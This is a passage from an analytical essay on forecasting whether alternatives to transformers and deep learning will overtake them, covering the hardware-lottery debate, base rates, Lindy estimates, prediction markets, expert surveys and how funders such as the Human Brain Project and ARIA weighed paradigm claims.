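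Software matters too. Symbolic AI had LISP and Prolog, two languages well suited to logic, and Hooker argues that they contributed to its long popularity. Neural network researchers had no comparable tool until Matlab added one in 1992, and many wrote their programs in low-level languages. Most of the specialized AI machines of the 1980s were also built for logic.

Hooker worries that hardware now favours the approaches that already dominate. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to language models that use diffusion, refining a whole passage step by step instead of writing it one token at a time. If chip makers optimise for transformers, diffusion models might never get efficient hardware, even if they would be better in the long run, which nobody knows yet.

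### The bitter lesson against the hardware lottery

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives almost the opposite account of why approaches lose. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it wins. Sutton's examples are chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997; Go, where search and self-play made decades of human knowledge irrelevant; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and computer vision. On this view, approaches lose on their merits, because they scale badly.

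The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He granted that Sutton's examples were good, but noted that the lesson fits a fashion among newcomers to AI for large learning networks over specialised designs. Sutton's essay contains a partial exception, since he says modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. People chose to build in these features, which survived because there were few of them and because convolutions run fast on GPUs.

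Hooker's objection applies to that last point. Sutton treats compute as getting cheaper for everybody, but in the past 15 years it has become cheap mainly for matrix multiplication. A method that can't use matrix multiplication may seem to scale badly only because it has run on slow machines. The two accounts agree on many cases, because a method that scales on the available machines wins under both. They differ on whether a method that lost scales badly or may only have lacked suitable hardware.

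| Case | Did it get suitable machines? | Did it improve with size? | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks before 2012 | Not until researchers could program GPUs | Yes, each larger LeNet read digits better | Hooker |
| Fifth Generation | Yes, Japan built machines for it | Faster logic didn't produce the promised abilities | Sutton |
| Cyc | It ran on ordinary computers | It grew only as fast as people could write assertions | Sutton |
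| Spiking networks | Yes, from several large organisations | Accuracy rose, but the energy savings were mostly in small networks | Mostly Sutton, though tools are still scarce |
| Capsule networks | No | Not beyond small images | Disputed |

"The Hardware Lottery" (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can fail because the available hardware doesn't suit it. Neural networks are the best example, but their error was already falling as the networks grew, years before good hardware arrived. Someone who blames hardware for an approach's poor results today should be able to show a similar trend at sizes that can already be trained.

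The dispute over why capsule networks haven't scaled shows what other evidence could help. Hooker points to how slowly capsule operations run on GPUs. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues argue in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) that the idea itself is at fault. A capsule network is supposed to build a parse tree, in which each part of an image belongs to one larger whole. They looked for such trees in trained networks of the 2017 design, found none, and concluded that scaling these networks beyond toy examples is most likely impossible.

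Both findings can be true, but Mitterreiter and colleagues have the more serious objection, because a faster chip would speed up the existing calculation without supplying a missing parse tree. Their objection applies to the 2017 design and not necessarily to every later kind of capsule. A proponent could settle the matter by training a capsule network on ImageNet, however long it takes. If the network is accurate but slow, Hooker is right about capsules, but if its accuracy is poor too, the hardware isn't the main problem.

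Other comparisons also separate an approach's merits from the hardware and software it runs on. Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs by counting operations, which doesn't depend on the chip, and the KANs still did worse on most tasks. The Qwen team's faster code showed that some of linear attention's slowness came from the software. Designing a new chip for every candidate would be too expensive, but writing better code for a promising one often isn't.

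### A checklist for new claims

AlexNet would have passed most of these questions in 2012, but few of the other claims above would have passed even half when they were made.

1. Would an expert in the rival method have chosen this baseline, and do both methods reach the same accuracy? The network that was 1,000 times faster than one fluid solver was seven times faster than a better one.
2. Which budget did the researchers match: weights, operations, time, energy or money? KANs often win on weights and lose on operations.
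3. How many settings did the researchers try for each side? A search over 25 settings can produce a lead of two standard deviations from nothing.
4. Is the gain larger than the difference between repeated runs of the baseline? In Zhao and colleagues' tests, three identical models differed by up to 0.4 points.
5. Did the inventors design the test, or does it ask for something built into the design? Numenta led on its own benchmark, and a network made of cubic curves is good at cubes.
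6. Which test produced the headline number? Vicarious became famous for CAPTCHAs, but its 300-fold figure came from photographs.
7. Does the lead hold or grow over at least three sizes? The Evolved Transformer's lead disappeared at the third.
8. Which component produces the gain, and could the mainstream method adopt it? A spline gave the MLP the KAN's advantage on formulas, and repeated rounds, not brain-like modules, did most of the work in HRM.
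9. How good will the rival be on the day the product ships? In the chip example, a promise that looked two years away took almost five.
10. If supporters blame the hardware, how accurate is the method when it can take as long as it needs? Nobody has a good answer for capsule networks on ImageNet.
11. Has a group with no stake in the method reproduced the result? Other teams did this for deep learning in speech and vision within a few years, and the gains grew.

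## Turning the record into a forecast

The record can help a forecaster estimate how often a particular challenger wins. It can also help estimate how long a mainstream method lasts before anything replaces it, but that estimate needs a different method.

### The outcome table

Twelve of the alternatives in this history have run long enough to score. Each gets one row, however many claims its supporters made, because Cyc's missed forecasts would otherwise dominate the table. Where supporters gave no date, the table uses a deadline of ten years after the claim.

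| Alternative | What its supporters expected | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Machines that translate speech and land aircraft | 1958 | 1968, assumed | Stalled |
| Fifth Generation | Japan leads computing with logic machines | 1982 | 1992 | Stalled |
| Cyc | Enough common sense to learn by reading | 1985 | 1995 | Stalled |
| Expert systems | Written expertise gives machines their power | About 1985 | 1995, assumed | Absorbed |
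| Neural networks trained by backpropagation | Their lead grows with the training data | 1995 | 2005, assumed | Overtook, in 2012 |
| Numenta | General intelligence from a theory of the neocortex | 2005 | 2015, assumed | Stalled |
| Vicarious | Cortex-inspired vision leads to general AI | 2013 | 2023, assumed | Stalled |
| Transformer | Better translation for less compute | 2017 | 2017 | Overtook |
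| Capsule networks | Better vision than convolutional networks | 2017 | 2027, assumed | Stalled |
| Neuromorphic chips | Products for server farms, then phones | 2017 | 2019 and 2022 | Niche |
| Neuro-symbolic hybrids, broadly defined | Symbols play a vital part in reasoning | 2018 | 2028, assumed | Absorbed |
| Replacements for attention | Equal quality for far less compute on long texts | 2023 | 2033, assumed | Absorbed |

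Three of these scores are provisional, because the deadlines for capsule networks, hybrids and replacements for attention have not passed. The ten-year rule can also settle a score too early. In 2005 neural networks were used for little besides reading cheques, so a strict scorer would have given them a final score of "niche" seven years before AlexNet.

Nine more claims are open. Five have deadlines: December 2027 for BDH-CQ, December 2028 for hybrids with symbols inside the network, January 2030 for LeCun's forecast about language models, June 2030 for HRM, and 2033 for Lenat and Marcus's claim about trustworthy AI. The other four, about Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, spiking language models, Extropic's chips and Unconventional AI's oscillators, have no deadline.

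### The base rate

Two of the twelve overtook the mainstream method, a raw rate of 17%. Raw rates mislead in small samples. If neither had won, the raw rate would be zero, and twelve failures are not enough to prove that challengers never win. The usual repair is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With $s$ successes in $n$ cases,

$$\hat p=\frac{s+1}{n+2}=\frac{2+1}{12+2}\approx 21\%$$

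The uncertainty is large. If we treat every rate as equally plausible before seeing the table, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 7% and 41%, even assuming the twelve cases are a fair sample.

The cases in the table aren't a representative sample. Cyc and the Fifth Generation are there because they were expensive and failed in public, so every history of AI covers them. Most failed claims were small and left little trace. The dozens of alternatives to attention on Gwern's list share a single row. One of them, a version of RWKV called Eagle 7B, briefly looked like a winner, and an old summary on Metaculus says it surpassed traditional transformers on benchmarks.

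The record also leaves out winners, because success makes them look inevitable. For a decade, the standard way to translate by computer was to match phrases using statistics. In 2014, neural networks caught up on English-to-French. The lecture slides *Attention & Transformers* give scores of 33.3 BLEU for the phrase-based system Moses, about 17 for an early neural network, and 34.8 for a combination of five larger networks. A sceptic could reasonably have dismissed that as a small lead that took a lot of compute. Neural networks took over translation within about two years, and hardly anyone now cites this as a case of one paradigm overtaking another.

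The rate moves a great deal with the choice of reference class.

| Reference class | Overtook | Cases | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 2 | 12 | 21% |
| All twelve, with a strict ten-year deadline | 1 | 12 | 14% |
| All twelve, counting "absorbed" as a success | 5 | 12 | 43% |
| Speech, images and translation as three separate wins for deep learning | 4 | 14 | 31% |
| Changed only the architecture | 1 | 3 | 40% |
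| Needed new hardware | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| All twelve plus 30 forgotten failures (an invented number) | 2 | 42 | 7% |

The two narrow classes are too small to use, even though they look more relevant to a particular claim. A forecaster can learn almost nothing from two or three cases. The 25% for approaches that needed new hardware, for example, comes entirely from the correction, since none of them has won.

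For a typical new claim, 7% is probably nearer the truth than 21%. If each of the nine open claims had a 21% chance, about two should succeed, mostly within a decade or so. The table has only two successes in the 68 years since the perceptron. At 7%, the expected number of successes is 0.6, which is still generous.

### Updating on a replicated win

A forecast should start from the base rate and move a long way from it when the evidence is good. Suppose a group with no stake in a new method tests it against a well-tuned mainstream baseline, with equal compute on both sides, and finds that the new method wins. As an illustrative guess, 60% of the methods that go on to overtake the mainstream would pass such a test at this stage, as would 10% of those that don't.

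Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds. A prior of 21% is odds of 3 to 11, and the evidence is six times as likely if the method is a future winner, so

$$\frac{P(\text{overtakes}\mid\text{win})}{P(\text{does not}\mid\text{win})}=\frac{3}{11}\times\frac{0.6}{0.1}=\frac{18}{11}$$

These odds correspond to a probability of 62%. With the 7% prior, the same evidence gives 31%. A single good result can therefore make an unlikely success a serious possibility, but the forecast still depends on the prior.

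The 10% chance that a mediocre method passes a replication is the least well-supported number here, and most of a replication's value as evidence depends on it. It roughly matches Zhao and colleagues' retest of changes to the transformer, in which two of 19 passed the strict threshold. Six of the 19 beat the baseline by more than the noise, so a looser test would let through about 32% of mediocre methods. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 6 to 1.9, and the posterior from 62% to 34%.

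A failed test should lower the forecast. On the same guesses, future winners fail 40% of the time and the rest fail 90% of the time, so a failure brings 21% down to 11%. A second win on the same benchmark is much weaker evidence than the first. Multiplying the odds by six again would give 91%, but if the benchmark happens to suit the method, both tests will show the same misleading lead. A win on a different task, or at ten times the size, is much better evidence.

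### The Lindy argument

The base rate applies to one challenger at a time, but someone planning around the transformer cares more about whether and when any challenger will replace it.

Scott Alexander gave a simple estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He answers people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, arguing that a new paradigm may be quite close. He relies on Lindy's law, the idea that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. *The Lindy Effect* (Dorsch, 2026) gives the example that the Bible should outlast Harry Potter, which should outlast this year's bestseller.

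The arithmetic needs one assumption. Let $a$ be the age of the mainstream method and $T$ the total time it will last. If today is a random moment in that lifetime, the fraction already used up, $a/T$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The method survives another $x$ years if $T$ is greater than $a+x$, which is the same as $a/T$ being less than $a/(a+x)$. So

$$P(\text{no successor for } x \text{ more years})=\frac{a}{a+x}$$

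The chance of a successor reaches 25% when $a/(a+x)=\tfrac34$, which gives $x=a/3$. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, so they are 9 and 16 years old.

| Chance that a successor has appeared | Transformer | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |

The estimate is sensitive to the starting date. The 25% point is 13 years away if deep learning began with the popular backpropagation paper of 1986, which would make it 40 years old, but under five years away if it began with AlexNet in 2012. Alexander's choice of 2010 is reasonable, but the method includes no rule for choosing the date.

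The formula also implies that the yearly risk of replacement, or hazard rate, falls with age. It is $1/(a+x)$, which is about 11% for the transformer today and half that in nine years. But a hazard rate needn't fall. In *The Lindy Effect*, skybrian gives the example of a radioactive particle, which is as likely to decay tomorrow as it was a million years ago. If the transformer's hazard stayed at 11%, the chance of a successor would be 28% after three years, close to Lindy's 25%, and 95% after 27 years, well above Lindy's 75%. Whether the hazard falls therefore hardly affects Alexander's short-range figures, but it does matter for the long-range ones.

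*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* suggests checking the rule by applying it to each year in the life of something that has died out. Its example is the wooden carts people used to roll down to the beach. The same check works for support vector machines, which led much of machine learning from the late 1990s to 2012, about 14 years. In year four, the rule's median forecast was that they would lead for four more years, but they led for ten. In year 13, the forecast was 13 more years, but they led for only one. For any lifetime, the median forecast puts the end too early in the first half and too late in the second. The rule is calibrated across many methods, but it can't be used to tell when a particular one is about to fall.

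Alexander considers whether the next paradigm might be harder to find than the last. He thinks growth in the number of researchers normally makes up for this, and that AI systems doing research will speed things up further, so he calls Lindy "a useful upper bound" on the wait. But more researchers don't necessarily try more ideas. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes work by Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues on computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. The work suggests that big breakthroughs draw attention to the winning approach and narrow the range of ideas. This is a hypothesis about research habits and isn't evidence that transformers have reached a ceiling.

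He also expects the big laboratories to leave new paradigms alone while language models keep improving with scale, then to try every existing alternative if scaling stops. Recent moves suggest that they aren't waiting. 虎嗅's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Google had paid about $2.7 billion two years earlier in a deal to bring him back. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that Jerry Tworek, who firmly believed at OpenAI that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, has changed his mind and is now one of two former laboratory leaders working on a next-generation architecture. Hiring people to look for a successor is much cheaper than training a huge model on one, so this is modest evidence for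 an earlier date.

The argument is weakest on how long a new method takes to become dominant. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but says most of that time went into scaling up, which the laboratories have now done. That holds for a design that runs on today's GPUs, but not for one that needs new chips, which take two to three years to develop. MiniMax's trouble with linear attention also shows that a design's weaknesses can stay hidden until the model is large. If a successor needs two years to prove itself, it must appear within one year to lead in three, and the chance of that is 10% by Lindy's law. But it could already exist, as neural networks did while support vector machines led. A 10% to 25% chance that something else leads by 2029 seems fair.

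The next paradigm could be as important as the transformer and still not be the one AGI requires. If AGI needs lasting memory and the next paradigm only reduces the computation needed to process long texts, AGI will have to wait for another. Alexander's 25% is the chance of a big new paradigm within three to five years, so the chance of getting the one AGI requires in that time must be lower.

### The Frankle–Rush wager and the markets

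Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush's bet will be settled on 1 January 2027. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still leads on most language benchmarks. A Manifold market on the outcome stood at 56% in August 2025, with 126 traders, and at 64% in April 2026, with 129. One trader stopped betting against Frankle because he expected researchers to stop searching for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

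Metaculus asks nearly the same question and gets a very different answer.

| Question | As of | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-like model leads on 1 January 2027 (Manifold) | April 2026 | 129 | 64% |
| Transformers lead on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 13 | 72% |
| Same question (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 19 | 98% |
| Transformers lose their dominance before 2028 (Manifold) | April 2026 | 6 | 15% |
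| Best public multimodal model is transformer-like at the end of 2027 (Manifold) | September 2025 | 10 | 63% |
| First AGI is a transformer (Manifold) | February 2026 | Not given | 44% |
| First robotic AGI is transformer-like (Manifold) | February 2026 | 8 | 31% |
| First AGI uses deep learning (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 267 | 95% |

The 98% on Metaculus and the 64% on Manifold are inconsistent. Any transformer is also transformer-like, so Frankle's proposition should be at least as likely as the Metaculus one. Confusion over the terms may explain part of the gap. According to a trader who asked him, Rush accepts a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its weights for each token, as long as the experts are transformers. Nobody on the page got a clear ruling on hybrids such as Jamba.

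All of these figures predate Kimi K3, but that hybrid doesn't hold most of the records and still keeps some ordinary attention layers. The laboratories ahead of it don't publish their designs. Frankle will very probably win, and Metaculus's forecast looks more accurate than Manifold's. If he loses, the most likely reasons are that a closed laboratory reveals a surprising design or that the two men decide a hybrid is not transformer-like.

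The Metaculus forecast is also a useful check on the Lindy rule. In November 2025 the transformer was 8.4 years old and the deadline was a little over a year away, so the rule gives a 12% chance of a successor by then. The forecasters said 2%. They could see that no rival was close, while the rule uses only the transformer's age. The rule is more useful for longer forecasts, where nobody can see the candidates yet.

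The small Manifold markets deserve little weight. *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* had six traders, and its 15% almost exactly matches the Lindy estimate for that period, which is probably a coincidence. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* had ten traders and depends on the sole judgement of the person who wrote it. The market on the first AGI being a transformer fell from 51% on 1 February 2026 to 44% three weeks later. For a question that may stay open for decades, a move that large reflects thin trading more than anything about architecture. The 31% in *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* comes from eight people.

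The deep learning question is better supported. Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* collected forecasts from 267 people, with a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. The mean is lower because a minority gave much lower numbers. Forecasters on a site like Metaculus are self-selected, and people who doubt that AGI is coming at all may skip a question about how it will work.

### Why most researchers can still doubt scaling

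These odds seem to clash with a much-quoted survey in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The survey received 475 responses from the association's community, 67% from academics and 19% from corporate researchers. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

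The 76% is a share of people, while the 95% is a probability that answers a different question. One coherent view can fit both, as well as the Manifold market's estimate. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI, a 75% chance that AGI will need new ideas but still come from large trained networks, and a 5% chance that it will come from something else entirely. She would tick "unlikely" on the survey and enter 95% on Metaculus. If she thinks that a third of those new ideas would keep attention at the centre, she would give a transformer $20+25=45\%$, within a point of the Manifold market.

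Press coverage made the clash look worse. The question was about current AI approaches in general, but The Decoder's headline is about language models, and TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models. Someone who thinks reasoning models or agents already go beyond scaling could answer the three versions differently.

Another AAAI result is harder to reconcile with the forecasts. When asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. That is roughly 160 people, because only slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents chose to answer the reasoning questions. Of those who did, 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they probably lean towards symbolic methods more than the rest do. It is also unclear how to measure the share. A language model that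 calls a solver might count as 5% symbolic by its code and 90% by the steps of its answer.

The survey is also getting old. The society published it in March 2025, a few months before language models reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad without symbolic tools. Some of the 61.8% may have changed their minds since.

### The case for a break with deep learning

LeCun and Marcus, the best-known critics of language models, don't expect AI to abandon deep learning. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning without a language model, and Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Both views are compatible with a "yes" on Metaculus.

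*For the Record* (2023), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, states a weak and a strong thesis about superintelligence. The weak thesis is that no deep learning system will be enough, including designs nobody has invented yet. The strong thesis is that the first superintelligence won't contain any deep learning, so even a few convolutional layers for processing images would refute it. The post defines deep learning better than most prediction markets do, as at least millions of randomly initialised parameters in largely uniform layers, updated by a simple algorithm such as backpropagation.

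The author made the prediction to be held to it, and gave no argument, date or probability. One reader put the probability of the strong thesis below 15%. Another objected that humans may build only AGI, which would then design the superintelligence. In that case the strong thesis could be true even though deep learning did everything humans needed it to do. The record of human challengers would also be weak evidence about what came next, because AI systems might search through designs far faster than research groups do.

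The strongest technical argument concerns learning on the job. Developers freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so nothing it does for a user changes the network. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that learning to imitate text is no substitute for continual learning. He believes that changes to a language model's later training couldn't supply it either, but he doesn't argue for that. Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated this under Alexander's essay. Supporters say a continual learner has to learn that way from the start. Opponents reply that every new model already updates its weights during reinforcement learning, and that laboratories have little reason to keep a released model learning when they replace it every few months. A company whose model had learned its business would have to teach the new model from scratch at each upgrade.

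This limitation is real, and the opponents' explanation is plausible but untested. But the solution could easily be another neural network, perhaps one whose weights keep changing in use. If Byrnes's argument is correct, it would count against today's language models but might not affect the answer to the Metaculus question.

The same readers discussed "hyperpolation", extending a pattern into a dimension that the examples don't cover, rather than filling in or continuing the pattern. Some thought language models systematically fail at this and so can't do creative research. One answered that people also find it harder than other kinds of generalisation. The objection has weakened since models began solving problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus also cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who has long argued that current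 models don't understand cause and effect.

None of these arguments includes a proposed replacement. They could still be right, since a critic can identify a fault without knowing how to fix it, but they give a forecaster nothing to test. A probability of about 5% for a complete break seems reasonable and is in line with the Metaculus median. The mean of the same forecasts would support 15%.

### How accurate experts have been

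Experts have recently underestimated how fast the mainstream method improves. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers its late 2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test is small, and a reader pointed out that 33% meant five of its 15 problems. But the institute had earlier found the same error on three larger benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

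In spring 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task a model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

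Anyone who claims that a new approach will overtake the mainstream method in five years needs to forecast how good the mainstream method will be by then, and experts have been guessing too low. Correcting for this error makes the new approach look worse, unless it benefits from the same advances in chips and data.

There is much less evidence on whether experts can predict a paradigm change. Jackel and Vapnik each lost a bet about neural networks, and Furber was wrong about chips for phones, a forecast he had given an 80% chance. Three forecasts from two fields are too few to show that experts are biased in either direction.

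Longer forecasts also depend on exactly what the experts are forecasting. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if so, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a date of 2047. These are predictions about the panel's future opinion, under a demanding definition that covers every kind of office work. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post for the panel, after readers objected to how it had reported a similar question. Several changes of architecture could happen by 2050. Under the Lindy formula, the transformer has a $9/33$, or about 27%, chance of lasting the next 24 years without a successor.

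## How funders can weigh claims of a new paradigm

A funder who gives a challenger a 5% chance of overtaking the mainstream may still be right to pay for it, because one success can be worth far more than many failures cost.

### Probability, gain and share

On average, a grant is worth

$$V = p\,G\,s - C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the approach succeeds, $G$ is the gain if it does, $s$ is the share of that gain that would not happen without the grant, and $C$ is the cost. Suppose a public funder is considering a £10 million grant for a new kind of chip. Success would be worth £5 billion to society, and a tenth of that depends on the grant, mostly because the chip would otherwise arrive later. With a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is £25 million, so the grant is a good bet. With a 0.5% chance, it is £2.5 million and the grant is a bad one. The two sides balance at 2%.

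A base rate gives a starting point for $p$, the chance that the approach succeeds. The gain can include more than a takeover, since society also benefits when the mainstream method absorbs a good idea. The share of the gain due to the grant is the easiest number to exaggerate, because applicants know their own plans better than they know who else would do the work. If private investors have already put a billion pounds into the same idea, a £10 million grant might account for 1% of the gain. With a 5% chance of a £5 billion gain, the grant's expected benefit would then be only £2.5 million.

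### The value of stopping early

The funder could instead split the £10 million into a first stage of £2 million and a second of £8 million, which it pays only if the team reaches a milestone. In this example, 90% of the approaches that would eventually succeed reach the milestone, as do 20% of the rest.

| Chance of success | Average net value, single grant | Average net value, two stages |
|---|---|---|
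| 5% | +£15.0 million | +£18.6 million |
| 1% | −£5.0 million | +£0.8 million |
| 0.5% | −£7.5 million | −£1.4 million |

Staging the funding lowers the break-even chance of success from 2% to about 0.8%, because the funder usually loses only the first £2 million. A bet with a 0.5% chance still loses money on average, but the expected loss is four fifths smaller.

A badly chosen milestone can make funding in stages worse than paying everything at once. If 40% of future winners miss the milestone and 10% of the others reach it (the guesses used earlier for an independent replication), the 5% bet is worth £12 million when funded in stages and £15 million when funded all at once. The more promising an approach looks, the more careful a funder should be about rejecting it on one early test.

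### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project was among the largest public investments in brain-like computing. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, promised in a 2009 talk to simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, saying "We can do it within 10 years." In an early statement of its goals, the project also promised "a new class of technologies with brain-like intelligence".

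The European Commission wanted "flagship" projects that would help European industry catch up with the United States. In January 2013 it chose Markram's Human Brain Project and one on graphene, with about €1 billion for each. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that a secret jury of 25 experts, most of them not neuroscientists, made the choice. Markram had been simulating a small column of rat cortex since 2005 without publishing a comprehensive, peer-reviewed account of the results. Such an account would have been the obvious milestone, but the Commission scaled up the idea without it.

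In 2014 the project's leaders cut its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 800 scientists eventually signed a letter of protest. A committee of 27 scientists examined the dispute and, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point. It found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that some of it went to board members' own projects. Markram also sat on every board that was supposed to advise him. The directors replaced the leadership in 2015, and the project shifted from simulating a brain towards building shared research tools.

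The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after receiving €607 million of the promised €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts the EU's share at €406 million, while the European Commission's final evaluation puts it at the full €607 million. Nobody had simulated a whole human brain by then, so Markram's promise counts as "stalled".

*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) is much more positive. It lists over 3,000 publications, a detailed brain atlas, a clinical trial of computer models for planning epilepsy surgery, and EBRAINS, an online platform of data and tools. These are real results, but the evaluation panel was not fully independent. Its five members had all taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and the interviews they cite were with people inside it. They acknowledge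 that nobody knows exactly how many people outside the consortium use EBRAINS. The project beat nine of its 15 performance targets, but many of those counted the institutions that used the platform or contributed to it. A project can do well on such targets without coming any closer to simulating a brain.

The neuromorphic work had a modest but useful result. Its two machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, existed before the project began. The project paid for software, opened the machines to outside users and supported a second generation. SpiNNcloud, a spin-off in Dresden, is now testing SpiNNaker2 with BMW and Infineon. This outcome fits the "niche" score for neuromorphic chips in general.

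The Human Brain Project received its money in four phases, but it had no agreed result that would stop the next payment, so outside scientists had to force the change of course. The US government's BRAIN Initiative met similar objections in 2013. It paused and asked 15 experts to spend a year defining the programme in public workshops, then had many teams compete for grants through ordinary peer review.

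The wording of a call for proposals can also make promises less reliable. Christoph Ebell, who became executive director of the Human Brain Project, described meetings in which someone asks scientists to write an idea up "in a more exciting way" and everyone then starts repeating the bigger promise. A funder who wants honest forecasts has to avoid choosing the most exciting one.

### ARIA's programme on cheaper AI computing

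The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set a goal as ambitious as Markram's but much easier to check. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, Bramhavar (2023) argued that natural systems process information far more efficiently than today's computers and that engineers could copy some of their methods. ARIA also funds only projects that are unlikely to happen without its money, so its selection rules take the share $s$ into account.

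ARIA's 2024 call for proposals, *Scaling compute*, aimed to cut the hardware cost of training large AI models more than 1,000-fold without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories. Its worked example was a system of 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs that trained a standard benchmark model in 58 minutes. ARIA put the cost of buying and running the system, excluding cooling and network switches, at £4.4 million, so a thousandfold cut would bring it to about £4,400.

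Several of the rules deal directly with problems that spoiled earlier comparisons:

- Teams working on matrix multiplication have to report efficiency for the whole system, not only the arithmetic. Many energy claims for spiking networks would have failed this rule.
- A separate test team checks the cost estimates and updates the baseline every six months. Nobody who receives research money can be on it.
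- Each project has measurable milestones every quarter, including "Go / No-Go" decisions.
- The whole programme lasts at most four years, and ARIA encourages plans that could succeed or fail sooner.

The call budgeted £26 million for the main hardware projects, £8 million for more radical ideas, £5 million for simulation software and £3 million, about 7% of the total, for testing the other projects' work.

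The programme's main weakness is that a team can meet its requirements with a working component and a calculation of how a full system would perform. A component can look excellent on its own but lose its advantage once memory and networking are added. ARIA later acknowledged this.

The baseline also moved within a year. In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) admitted that the original targets covered only the first stage of training and missed the compute that reasoning models use when they answer. He asked the funded teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical one, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, because technical measures miss much of what makes hardware useful. ARIA responded by paying for regular public reports on the cost and performance of commercial hardware until autumn 2027, a kind of adjustment that Japan's Fifth Generation project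 never made.

ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes the programme's next step, a £50 million laboratory that will build a new experimental rack of AI hardware every six months and compare it with commercial systems on real workloads. The first three racks test older GPUs, mixtures of different accelerators and optical network switches. These experiments are useful but closer to the mainstream than the noisy, brain-like circuits that inspired the programme.

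The 2026 article also says that the original target was to cut the cost of "running large-scale AI", but the 2024 call was about training. Bramhavar had chosen training because companies were already working on the cost of running models. There may be good reasons for the change, but a scorer should record both versions. No team has yet demonstrated the thousandfold saving, and the claim is "open".

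### Private money, 2025 and 2026

Private investors have recently made much larger bets than ARIA.

| Company | Money raised | Valuation | Backers include | What it is building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion (March 2026) | $3.5 billion before the new money | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia, Samsung | World models |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million (January 2026), then $1 billion (October 2026) | $1.5 billion, then $6 billion | Index Ventures, Lux Capital, Sequoia, Alphabet's GV, Nvidia | Ways to train models with less data and keep chips busier |
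| Arlequin AI | €28 million (September 2026) | Not given | redalpine, OTB Ventures, a French state defence fund, Xavier Niel | Networks that learn from the connections in data |

Unconventional AI's December 2025 funding round belongs in the same group. Not all of these rounds are bets on an alternative paradigm. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes Flapping Airplanes as a company without products or revenue whose main idea is to use each chip and each piece of data more efficiently. If the company succeeds, it could strengthen the mainstream method.

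Arlequin AI does not claim that it will overtake the mainstream. In *France's Arlequin AI raises €28m to build alternative AI architecture* (Butcher, 2026), one of its founders says its networks are "not here to replace LLMs". They look for patterns in connections, such as a chain of individually legal payments through which someone sends money back to himself. Even if Arlequin succeeded completely, its score would be "niche".

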